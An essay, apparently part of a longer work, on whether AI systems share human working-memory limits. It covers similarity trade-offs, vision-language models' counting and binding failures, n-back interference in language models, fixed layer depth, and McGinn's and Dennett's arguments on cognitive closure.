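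A machine that always picked the highest similarity would do far better. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected each similarity, the right item would still beat any single rival in all but about one case in two billion, and with a million rivals the machine would make a mistake less than once in 2,000 tries (own calculations). Crowding would still limit it, because as more items shared the same scale, the nearest rivals would become so similar to the right item that the noise would eventually hide the difference. The number of items it could hold would depend on the noise and the length of the scale, and there is no reason why it should be seven.

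Psychologists have used the proportional rule to describe human choices since the 1950s, and the attention mechanism in language models also weights items by similarity instead of selecting one, so the rule isn't arbitrary. But it describes how these systems retrieve items, which makes it part of their architecture.

Frankland and colleagues address a related worry in a footnote. Without any noise, the trade-off disappears, because the narrowest spread is then best for both tests, but a tiny amount of noise brings it back. They discovered this by accident when an earlier version of the simulation, which had no added noise, still showed the trade-off. The computer stored similarities with limited precision, so very small ones became indistinguishable. More precision weakened the trade-off, but the highest precision available on their machine did not remove it, and they conclude that no physically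 achievable precision would.

A rough calculation shows why precision helps so little. In the simulation, the similarity of two values a distance x apart is e^(−2x/μ), where μ is the spread. Suppose the machine can't detect a similarity below 10⁻¹⁵. Similarity falls to that level at a distance of about 17μ, so to compare items anywhere on the scale, the machine needs a spread of at least 1/17 of the scale's length. Under the proportional rule, its answers scatter over an effective width of about 2.7μ. The scale therefore has room for only 17 / 2.7 ≈ 6 distinguishable items, or about 2.7 bits. Lowering the floor to 10⁻³⁰ would make room for about 13. To reach 1,000 items, the machine would have to detect similarities of around 10⁻²³⁶⁰.

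This supports the footnote, but only for a machine that stores similarities in this form. The simulated features are whole numbers from 1 to 256, so a machine could store each one exactly in 8 bits. It could then subtract one from another to find both the exact match and the nearest neighbour, passing both tests without error on an ordinary chip. The footnote therefore shows that a particular calculation needs impossible precision, but a machine can easily avoid that calculation.

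Frankland and colleagues could answer that things in the world don't come labelled with whole numbers. A brain or a network has to learn which things are alike, and the codes it learns will be noisy and overlapping. This is a good reason to expect the limit in systems that use a single set of learned codes for everything. It doesn't rule out a machine that also keeps an exact copy of each item, and uses the copy to identify the item and the learned codes to generalise.

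Language models come fairly close to such a machine, because they keep every item of a conversation available in their context, the text they can refer back to. They still have trouble. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examined 15 models from three families and found that they could locate the right item, but that the contents of other items interfered when they used it to make a decision. A longer context doesn't by itself solve this, according to *Unable to Forget* (2025). So storing everything exactly isn't enough if the machine then mixes the items together to reach an answer. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* recommends separating the contents of the items from the decision, which suggests that better design could reduce the interference. (Networks that process images show similar problems, which deserve a discussion of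 their own.)

### A curve for the trade-off

The trade-off is easier to see in a simplified mind, for which *Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) derives it exactly. This mind treats two things as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other and as unrelated otherwise. Let b be the share of all possible things within that distance of a given one, and assume that b is the same whichever thing is chosen.

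In the identification test with two items, the probe is identical to one of them. The other falls within the distance with probability b, in which case the mind has to guess and is wrong half the time. So

P(identify) = 1 − b/2.

In the similarity test, the probe is something new, and the mind has to say which item is closer. If exactly one item is within the distance, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), the mind gets it right. Otherwise it guesses. So

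P(generalise) = ½ + b(1 − b).

| Share counted as similar (b) | Identifies correctly | Generalises correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

As b rises from 0 to 0.5, the mind generalises better but identifies items less accurately. Beyond 0.5, it treats too many things as similar, and gets worse at both.

With n items, the mind has to guess among all those that fall within the distance, and its chance of identifying the right one becomes

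P(identify) = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb).

For large n this is close to 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items roughly halves the accuracy. At b = 0.5, the value that suits generalisation between two items, accuracy is 75% for two items, 47% for four and 28% for seven. But at b = 0.1 it is still 75% for seven items, and at b = 0.001 it is 95% for a hundred (own calculations). The mathematics therefore predicts how accuracy falls but not a particular limit, which depends on how broadly the mind generalises. Nurisso and colleagues also note that a smaller b is better for generalisation when there are many items to compare.

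Their result, like the simulation, requires some loss of precision. If similarity falls off exponentially and the mind can calculate it exactly, a steep enough fall allows perfect scores on both tests. Whether the result applies to real systems therefore depends on whether they lose precision in the way it requires.

Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network on 50 points arranged in a circle. Training it only to reproduce its input improved identification but not generalisation. When they trained it to judge which points were closest, the similarity it learned between points fell steadily with distance and was zero beyond a certain distance. They had not specified this cut-off, but the network's design helped produce it, because its output units turn every negative value into zero. During training, the network's performance closely followed a version of the curve for steadily falling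 similarity.

They found the same trade-off in a larger network that processed photographs of birds. The more they trained it to judge which species were evolutionarily close, the worse it became at telling species apart. They also found signs of limited precision in language models and in models that take images, but they acknowledge not having demonstrated the trade-off itself in large models. Their theory doesn't yet cover compositional codes, so it leaves out the part of Frankland and colleagues' argument that concerns binding.

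### Doing several tasks at once

Shared codes could also explain why people find it hard to do several things at once. Someone who sees the word "green" printed in red ink can read the word or name the ink's colour. Both tasks use the same codes for spoken words, so doing them together would activate "green" and "red" at the same time. A mind with a separate set of codes for each task could keep the two responses apart, but it would have to learn the words twice.

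The cognitive scientist Sebastian Musslick and colleagues showed in 2017 that artificial networks face this choice. Networks that shared codes between tasks learned faster but could perform fewer tasks at once. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) adds that networks tend to develop shared codes by themselves when their tasks have something in common, and that these codes help them generalise. *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) reports that even a modest amount of sharing strictly limits how many tasks a network can perform at once. Frankland and colleagues report that the effect hardly depends on network size, so adding units of the same kind wouldn't help much.

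*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) notes that the early experiments used shallow networks and simple artificial tasks. It extends the work to deep networks and examines how an agent should balance the two kinds of efficiency.

This suggests an answer to Meister's puzzle about why people can't think a thousand thoughts in parallel. Many psychologists attributed the restriction to a central mechanism with little capacity, like a computer's single processor. On the newer account, the brain may have plenty of capacity, but it runs tasks that share codes one at a time because they would corrupt one another if they ran together.

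Unlike a brain, a machine can run several copies of the same trained network. Each copy would have the same overlapping codes, but the copies wouldn't share any units, so one could read the word while another named the ink, without further training. A machine could therefore avoid much of the problem by using more hardware. This is consistent with the results of Musslick and colleagues, which concern a single network. The copies would still need to combine their results whenever one task depended on another.

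### Practice, new codes and taking turns

Frankland and colleagues describe several ways people get round the limit. One is to form a conjunctive code for something they meet often. People then need not hold the letters of a familiar word separately, and they may hold a string such as 1066 as a single date. Miller called such units chunks. On this account, people can hold several chunks at once, however many bits each carries, because the chunks' codes have little in common. With enough training, people have learned to remember a string of 100 random digits by recoding it into familiar units.

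Practice similarly gives tasks their own codes, which is why an experienced driver can talk while driving. These codes take a long time to develop and are less flexible than the ones they replace. Practice also can't help with a combination that is new to someone, and most tests of working memory use new combinations.

People can also process new items one at a time. A person who attends only to the upper left corner of a display has one colour and one shape to link, so the binding problem doesn't arise. At a fifth of a second per item, however, a million items would take more than two days (own calculation). A faster machine would finish sooner, but it would still have to prevent each new item from interfering with the result for the previous one.

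Neither practice nor taking turns helps much with some sentences. "The key the guard the thief bribed lost opened the gate" is grammatical and has only eleven words, but most readers have to work out that the thief bribed the guard, who lost the key. Longer sentences are often much easier. Frankland and colleagues point to evidence that the difficulty comes from holding several phrases with similar roles in mind at once, before reaching the verbs that show which belongs with which. This is a soft limit, because anyone with a pencil can draw lines between the nouns and the verbs.

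### A store that is hard to learn to use

Even a mind with plenty of storage has to learn how to manage it. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) separated the problem of storage from the problem of learning to manage it. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to keep track of changing symbols. It had full access to everything it had seen, so storage was not a limit. They varied only how many symbols it had to maintain at once, and the task became harder to learn as that number grew. They suggest that human working memory may be small because a larger one would have been too difficult to learn to use.

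This would be a limit of architecture and training, and probably a soft one, since something hard to learn may still be learnable with more examples or a better method. It also needn't apply to a machine whose designers build the store themselves. A complete record matching a million colours to a million positions takes about 2.3 MB (own calculation), and an ordinary program can look up any entry without confusing it with the others. The difficult part is training a network to consult such a record when it needs to, and to use one entry without letting the others affect the answer, while still generalising well.

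## Human-like limits in artificial networks

Some artificial networks share human limits although they have no biological neurons. Humans can take in only about four items at a glance, and researchers can test this limit directly in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

### Counting and searching in 2024

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on pictures of 1 to 20 simple objects. The models counted up to five objects well, but their accuracy fell sharply with six or more. Models that generate images had similar trouble when asked for a particular number of animals or foods.

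In another test, the models had to detect whether a picture contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle and everything else was a red circle, they were always right, however many red circles there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and did much worse as the number grew. People show the same contrast. They notice a uniquely coloured object at once, but they have to check objects one at a time to find the green L, and they make mistakes if they have to hurry.

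Campbell and colleagues attribute the difference to the binding problem. The code for green is enough to find a green circle among red ones, but a red L and a green T together activate the codes for both green and L, even when there is no green L. The number of objects can't explain the difference, since both kinds of picture could contain up to 50.

In a further test, the models had to list all the objects in a picture. Some pictures had many sets of three objects, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more mistakes on pictures with more of these sets.

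The models also counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. On the binding account, the network easily confuses identical objects because they share colour and shape codes and differ only in position. But some of the advantage of varied objects may have a simpler explanation. The models had to describe each picture before giving the number. A description of six different objects is naturally a list with six entries, which the models could then count, while a description of six red circles may just be "several red circles".

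### How far models could count in 2026

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine newer models on pictures of black dots. For each model they found the largest number up to which it gave the exact answer at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Exact up to | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3–20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6–7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6–15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 6–9 |
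| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4–9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3–12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6–50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50–200 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100–200 |

The two best models could count about 30 times as far as the models of 2024, but they didn't necessarily take in 150 dots at a glance, because many of the models write hidden reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote about 480 tokens (words or parts of words) per picture, and over 3,000 when there were 150 dots. A person with that much time could also count 150 dots.

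Turning off hidden reasoning reduced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's range from seven dots to four, and GPT-5 mini's from seven to two. The two Qwen models, which wrote no hidden reasoning, reached six and seven. So the models that had to answer immediately could count only two to seven dots, much like people who see a picture for a fifth of a second. Jia and colleagues could not turn off the reasoning in Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its range without reasoning is unknown.

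The models found photographs harder. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model gave the exact number 52% of the time, and on those with 61 to 80 objects, the best score was about 20%. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in appearance, so some of these errors probably come from failing to recognise an object rather than from losing count. Jia and colleagues did not test the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

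### Shared codes, missing examples or a weak link

These failures could be due to the binding problem, but a network may also fail because its training didn't include the right examples. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained an image network on pictures of one to six white circles. When the circles varied more in size than in training, the network still recognised four circles 96% of the time, but five only 67% and six only 55%. This looks like human subitizing, except that a person who can recognise three circles at a glance can also recognise three triangles. The network recognised three triangles only 36% of the time, usually mistaking them for four, and it did about as badly when the circles were black on white. After Wu and colleagues retrained the network on the outlines of varied shapes, it recognised four objects 93% of the time,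 five 79% and six 92%.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a much more abrupt failure in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They taught a small model to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. The model made no mistakes within those ranges. It was never right with 50 to 99 stones, although it could count that many characters. It often answered 49, 5 or 6, or gave no answer. Its text counting failed in the same way at 100 characters, so it had not learned a general rule for counting either characters or stones.

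Pang and colleagues think the model detected the stones accurately but could not connect their quantity to the right number word. To test this, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to detect whether each point on the board had a black stone. Adding up the probe's outputs gave the correct total even for 120 stones. The model could also compare a picture with a text and report whether there were as many stones as characters. For 50 to 99 stones, it got more than 70% of these comparisons right, where guessing would give 50%. In Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, the probe was nearly exact up to 20 stones, while the model's own answers became unreliable after about five.

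However, the researchers, not the network, added up the stones. The probe shows that the network's internal code records where every stone is, but a photograph does that too without recording the total. The comparison test is better evidence that the model had some information about the total, but 70% is far below what an exact count would give. The network could therefore be failing at adding up the stones as well as at naming the result.

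*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) makes the best case for shared codes. It found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents coloured letters with partly overlapping codes when they have the same colour or the same shape. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with what a compositional code would produce, and at 0.63 with what a conjunctive code would. When the model searched for a target, it attended most to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

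They then trained the model to count up to ten objects in two ways. One version gave the number straight away, while the other first listed each object's position, colour and shape. Both learned the task, but with 11 to 15 objects the first version's accuracy dropped to zero, while the second still did well. They also trained both versions to search for a single target and then tested them on pictures with several. The extra targets should have made the search easier, yet only the version that listed the objects did well, which suggests that the other had learned a shortcut that worked only on the training pictures.

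The counting result is compatible with all three explanations. The version that lists objects also numbers them as it goes, so it can read the total from its last entry. This avoids a weak link between vision and number words just as well as it avoids overlapping codes. The search result is more specific because the answer is only true or false, so difficulty in finding the right number word can't explain it.

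Listing objects one by one helps only if the model can locate them accurately. Jia and colleagues gave their nine models a tool for placing numbered tags on a picture, without extra training. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, four models scored higher with the tags, but only one improved clearly. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the dots fell from 48% to 18%. Even the tags it placed on dots or objects were typically off by about 4% of the picture's shorter side, compared with 0.16% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the experimenters secretly removed one of Gemini's tags, it put the tag back 84% of the time, so it was evidently using the tags to keep track.

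Each of the three explanations probably accounts for part of the evidence, and none depends on biological neurons. Shared codes explain why a green L is hard to find and a green circle is not, even among the same number of objects. Missing training examples explain why a model can fail at 50 after performing perfectly at 49. The two can work together, because a model with shared codes needs to go through the objects one at a time, and it may do so only if its training taught it how. The case for a weak link between vision and language is less clear, since much of it depends on a total the researchers calculated themselves.

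### Number size inside language models

Language models also seem to represent numbers on a compressed scale, as people do. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that their internal codes for large numbers are closer together than those for small ones, much like a logarithmic scale. Other researchers had found evenly spaced codes. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that both can be right. Any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so a probe can find even spacing on a scale that is compressed overall.

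Cacioli gave two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sentences containing 26 different numbers between 1 and 1,000, and measured how far apart the resulting internal states were. In Llama, the ratio between two numbers accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance at the layers where the pattern was clearest, while the difference accounted for 14% to 32%. Durations and lengths showed the same pattern.

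The compression may come from the text the models learn from. In a large sample of web pages, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as 1/n^0.77, so 10 appears about six times as often as 100 (own calculation). This decline is slower than the 1/n² in the efficient-coding account of the human number sense, but it still favours a code that is more precise for small numbers. Cacioli concludes that these statistics may be enough to produce such a code, without a brain's energy constraints.

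But people wrote those web pages, and they may mention small numbers more often partly because they find them easier to think about. If so, the models may have learned a human habit from the text. A machine that learned about quantities from its own sensors might develop a different scale.

A compressed scale is also weak evidence of what a model can do. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama had a Weber fraction of 0.20, which is typical of people, but Mistral showed no such pattern. Both performed at chance when comparing durations and lengths, although they represented these on the same kind of scale. Changing the size information in the later layers, where the compression was clearest, affected the comparisons hardly more than a random change did, but in early layers it had about four times the effect of a random change. The compressed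 scale in the later layers may therefore have little to do with how the models compare numbers.

### Memory tests

In the n-back test, a standard measure of working memory, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT showed a limit much like the human one, even though it could look back at every letter in the series.

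*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* reports that the median sensitivity of 15 models fell from 2.57 for matches one place back to 0.52 for matches six places back, on the standard measure, where guessing scores zero. Most false alarms came from near misses. In the two-back test, the models typically accepted 79% of letters that matched one place too early or too late, but only 4% of other letters that didn't match.

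To find out why, the experimenter partly erased the identity of every earlier letter except the right one. This improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons, and the largest model then did better at three-back than it normally did at two-back. Sharpening the models' attention hardly helped. The improvement from erasing supports the idea that the other letters were interfering, but erasing isn't a practical remedy because the experimenter had to know which letter to spare. The models were fairly small and old by 2026 standards, so larger ones may handle the interference better.

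Old information can also interfere with new. *Unable to Forget* describes a test in which a model reads a long series of updates to the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art", and then has to give the latest value for each. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. Telling the models to ignore earlier values made little difference. People also get worse at such tasks as updates accumulate, but only up to a point, perhaps because they can discard an old value when a new one arrives.

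In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in a category. When each category had 300 values, the models were right about the first value 25% of the time on average, and about the latest only 3% of the time. In people, new material more often displaces old, although this depends on the task. When the models gave a wrong value, it nearly always came from the list, so they were mixing up the order of the values rather than inventing them. Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well with first and latest values, which suggests that the imbalance isn't built into every model of this kind.

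The comparison with people is loose for a list this long. With 46 categories and 300 values each, it has 13,800 entries, far more than memory experiments usually use. A person with a notepad would cross out each old value and write in the new one, and an ordinary program would do the same, so it would never need to keep more than 46 values.

Models also have trouble with long texts in which nothing is updated. *Instruction Capacity* describes a test of 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens. Each question shared no words with the passage that answered it. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of the models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. In another test, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of its instructions when given 500.

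### A fixed number of layers

Language models have a limit that people don't share in the same form. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token it passes its input through a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). Each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row the model can do before it produces the next token, however hard the question is.

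For example, suppose a list links 17 to 4, 4 to 92, and so on, and the question is which number you reach from 17 after a certain number of links. A model with 32 layers that follows one link per layer could follow 32 links. A faster method would work on the whole list at once. The first layer finds where two links lead from every number, the second combines these results to cover four links, the third covers eight, and ten layers cover 1,024 (own calculation). But the model would have to learn this method, it would still run out of layers on a long enough chain, and many problems have no known shortcut of this kind.

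Writing out the intermediate steps removes this bound. Once the model has written "4", that token becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from 4 instead of 17. Each pass then needs to follow only one link, and the model can follow as many links as it has room to write down. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can compute through up to 32,000 layers in sequence (own calculation). The network is unchanged, and its text helps it as pencil and paper help a person.

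Signals in the brain can go round in loops, so people aren't limited to a fixed number of layers and can keep thinking about a problem without writing anything down. But when they have to answer after a brief glance, they too have time for only a few steps in a row. This may be one reason their quick judgements resemble those of a model that has to answer immediately.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* includes a small demonstration in which a single-layer network got worse at the n-back test as n increased, but adding a second layer removed the decline. The difficulty in that case was picking out the right position rather than following a long chain of steps.

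Written reasoning has limits of its own. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the chance that every step in a 1,000-step chain is right is 37% (own calculation). The model also has to choose suitable steps. Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to show its reasoning while counting the dots in pictures of 80 or more. It counted row by row in 6 of 30 answers, and all six were correct. In the other 24, it estimated the number of dots in each region of the picture and added the estimates, and only eight were correct. It could count reliably to only 80 dots with visible reasoning, compared with 150 when it gave only the answer after hidden reasoning.

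### One pass and the whole system

These failures look odd beside what AI could do in mathematics by then. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When the tier was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set.

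Jia and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so there is no evidence here that the same model can solve these problems but fail to count dots. Both could be true, though. A model can work through a mathematical problem in writing, try several approaches and check each step, so the limit on a single pass matters much less. Human mathematicians can't tell at a glance whether a tray holds 20 or 22 marbles either, and that doesn't mean they are bad at mathematics.

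A system can often get around a limit on a single pass by working step by step or using a tool, so the limit mainly determines when it has to do so. For example, a model that can run programs could count black dots on a white background exactly with a few lines of code. The limit still matters when there is no time for more steps, as when a robot has to react quickly. It also matters when the model fails to slow down when it needs to, or when slowing down doesn't help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, reasoned before it answered and still got most of the crowded photographs wrong.

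So a failure in one pass shows only what a network can't do without help. To find the machine's limits, researchers need to test the complete system, with its written reasoning and tools. Conversely, the high score in mathematics doesn't show that the network has lost its one-pass limits, because the system may have become very good at working around them.

### Against a single scale of intelligence

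Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think there is no good answer to whether a system that can do research-level mathematics but can't count a crowd is more or less intelligent than a person. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are many of both, and no way of grouping and weighting them is clearly the right one. Someone could choose weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but other equally reasonable weights would give a very different result.

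If one imaginary mind scores 98 in mathematics and 40 in counting crowds, and a second scores 5 and 99, the first has the higher weighted average only if mathematics gets more than about 39% of the weight (own calculation). Nothing about either mind determines which weight is correct.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people usually don't. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle makes a mistake no human would make. If intelligence were a single quantity, one such mistake could show that the classifier was far below human level. But people fall for optical illusions, and this isn't evidence that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high IQ test score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

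The argument works well against a single scale, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one mind is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it scores higher however anyone weights the tasks. Strong AI can still be defined this way, as a machine that is at least as good as people at nearly everything people can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that this makes human abilities the standard. That is a fair objection to a general definition of intelligence, but human abilities are the right standard for asking whether a machine would share human limits.

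They also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because a different architecture makes different weaknesses likely but doesn't guarantee that machines will stay worse than people at anything. For example, leading models could reliably count only about five objects in 2024, but by 2026 two leading models could count 150 dots.

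## Whether some ideas are closed to a mind

A person who can't tell at a glance whether a tray holds 20 marbles or 22 still has the idea of 22. They are limited only in how much they can take in at once and how precisely. A monkey, by contrast, seems unable to form the idea of an electron at all, so extra memory or more time in a laboratory probably wouldn't help. If humans have gaps like this, a strong AI might have the same gaps, different ones or none.

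### The argument from other animals

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to a person. The argument for human closure builds on this comparison:

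1. Minds are natural organs, and each kind of mind has its own particular powers of forming concepts.
2. Some animals plainly lack concepts of things that exist, as monkeys lack the concept of an electron.
3. Human minds are natural organs too.
4. So there are probably things that exist of which humans can form no concept.

The argument assumes that what exists doesn't depend on what anyone can think. Few people would deny this about electrons, which existed long before physicists thought of them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the general view and argued that there could be properties humans will never grasp.

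The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. According to Boudry and colleagues, he considers it a "truism" of modern biology that human understanding has limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an evolutionary reason for these limits. People's ancestors could have children without understanding the universe at large, so natural selection did not favor the brainpower needed to understand it.

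Pinker's reason wouldn't apply to a machine that engineers built to do science, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor's would. He argued that every finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent.

A definite structure doesn't always leave something out, though. The ten digits and the rule for combining them have a definite structure and can represent every whole number. They can also encode pictures, tunes and books, as computer files do. Fodor therefore also needs the claim that no mind's structure lets it grasp every idea. The comparison with monkeys doesn't establish this, because humans may have passed a threshold that monkeys haven't.

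### McGinn's case about consciousness

McGinn argued that humans are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He thought such a property must exist, because brains produce experiences and miracles don't happen in nature.

Colin McGinn imagined a mind in which every idea is a copy of something perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas were. This mind could never think of atoms, because it could not perceive them. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it would stay puzzled forever, although nothing about melting is mysterious in itself. McGinn thinks humans are in a similar position with consciousness.

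People can study consciousness by introspection or by examining the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. The senses present the brain as an object in space, with parts of various shapes and colours, and McGinn thinks no property of that kind could explain the brain's link to experience. Scientists can infer things they can't perceive, such as molecules, but on his account they reached the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of visible objects. Smaller versions of what is visible in a brain would explain experience no better. He thinks more adventurous theories wouldn't help either, because explaining physical data requires only physical properties.

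This last step treats the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers can also record brain activity while people report what they experience, and then look for a theory that explains both sets of data. Such a theory might introduce a property that neither set would have required by itself. McGinn argues that ideas drawn from one set can't explain how it relates to the other, but the idea of this property needn't come from either set alone. He hasn't shown that humans couldn't form that idea, though nobody appears to have formed it yet.

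Another of McGinn's arguments builds on Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. As The Transmitter recounts it, Nagel argued that people can't know a bat's conscious experience. McGinn reasons that a complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation, so anyone who understood the theory would have to understand that experience. Since humans can't understand the experience, they can't understand the theory.

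Someone may be able to understand a theory about an experience without having had the experience. A person born blind can learn which wavelengths of light people call red and which cells in the eye respond to them. Philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge leaves out something the theory would need. If it does, a machine would face the same barrier with any experience unlike its own. A machine that had experiences might be able to add new ones by adding sensors, which would make the limits on what it could understand different from a human's.

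McGinn distinguishes relative closure, which affects only some kinds of mind, from absolute closure, which affects every possible mind. Armadillos cannot do arithmetic, but humans can, so that closure is relative. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness. If every mind must base its concepts on perception or introspection, the closure is absolute. But people seem to form mathematical concepts without either, so he can just about conceive of a mind that thinks about brains and experiences as people think about numbers. Such a mind might find the problem of consciousness easy.

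McGinn says that more intelligence alone would not overcome cognitive closure. Our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size, he says, and would still be stumped if they formed their concepts about the world as we do. On his view, then, a machine that was a million times faster than a person but formed concepts in the same way would be closed to the same ideas.

The strength of this argument depends on McGinn's picture of the mind. Pérez points out that one of McGinn's main reasons for closure is a modular conception of the mind, roughly the view that it is made up of specialised parts with restricted jobs. McGinn later proposed that humans can understand something only by breaking it down into simple elements and finding laws for how they combine. Boudry and colleagues call this speculative and think it has little to do with current cognitive science.

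### Can a mind understand a question but not its answer?

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) accepted that some things might be forever beyond human understanding, but he was scathing about McGinn's argument and complained that McGinn had hardly looked at what people can do with the aids they have built. He wrote that an unaided brain probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus or photosynthesis, and that people grasp these with the help of pencils, blackboards and, above all, language.

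Dennett also denied that the monkey is a good comparison. The monkey isn't baffled by questions about electrons because it can't understand them, whereas people understand many questions about consciousness. He asked McGinn for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

McGinn's examples don't quite meet this demand. He mentions children, who often understand a question before they can understand its answer, but most of them gain that understanding as they grow up. He also describes a mind without the idea of atoms, but that mind is imaginary. A simple case from geometry shows that a set of methods can be enough to pose a problem but not to solve it. With a compass and an unmarked ruler, anyone can draw an angle of 60 degrees and ask how to construct a third of it. The mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no sequence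 of steps with these two tools will produce an angle of exactly 20 degrees. Adding two marks to the ruler makes the construction possible.

The ruler and compass example shows that being able to state a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. It also supports Dennett's complaint about tools, since one small addition removed the barrier. But a ruler and compass aren't a mind, so they aren't an example of Dennett's creature.

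Dennett argued against Chomsky and Fodor by pointing out that both had praised the human ability to parse an unlimited number of sentences. He asked why, if people can understand all the sentences of a language, they could not understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

This argument has two gaps. People can parse a sentence without understanding it, as most can with "the electron has half-integer spin". And an unlimited number of sentences need not include every idea, just as the even numbers are unlimited but include no odd ones. Dennett could reply that languages acquire new words, so what they can express isn't fixed. But someone has to be able to learn what the new words mean, and McGinn claims that for some words nobody could.

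Boudry and colleagues think McGinn's position is close to paradoxical. To know that humans can never understand consciousness, he would have to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't match. This objection is too strong in one respect, because Wantzel could prove that trisecting every angle with a ruler and compass was impossible without producing the trisected angle. He needed an exact list of what a ruler and compass can do. Nobody has an exact list of the ways in which humans form concepts, let alone one that covers every tool they might invent. A proof of human closure could therefore exist in principle, but nobody is close to one.

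### Using a theory that nobody can picture

McGinn describes how bewildered people feel when they try to connect the mind with the brain. Boudry and colleagues think this bewilderment is evidence only that the answer would be hard to imagine, not that nobody could find and use it. Vlerick and Boudry had already made this criticism of McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). It relies on the distinction between representational and imaginative access. People can reason about a thousand-sided figure, for example, without picturing it.

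Quantum mechanics is their main example. It gives extremely accurate predictions, but even the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understood it. The theory assigns each possible outcome an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex. The probability of the outcome is the square of the amplitude's size. If an outcome can happen in two ways that nothing distinguishes, physicists add the two amplitudes and then square the size of the total.

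Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of ½. With only one route open, the probability that it arrives is (½)² = ¼. With both open, the amplitudes add to 1, so the particle is certain to arrive. At a second detector, the amplitudes are ½ and −½. Either route alone again gives a probability of ¼, but with both open the amplitudes add to zero, so the particle never arrives.

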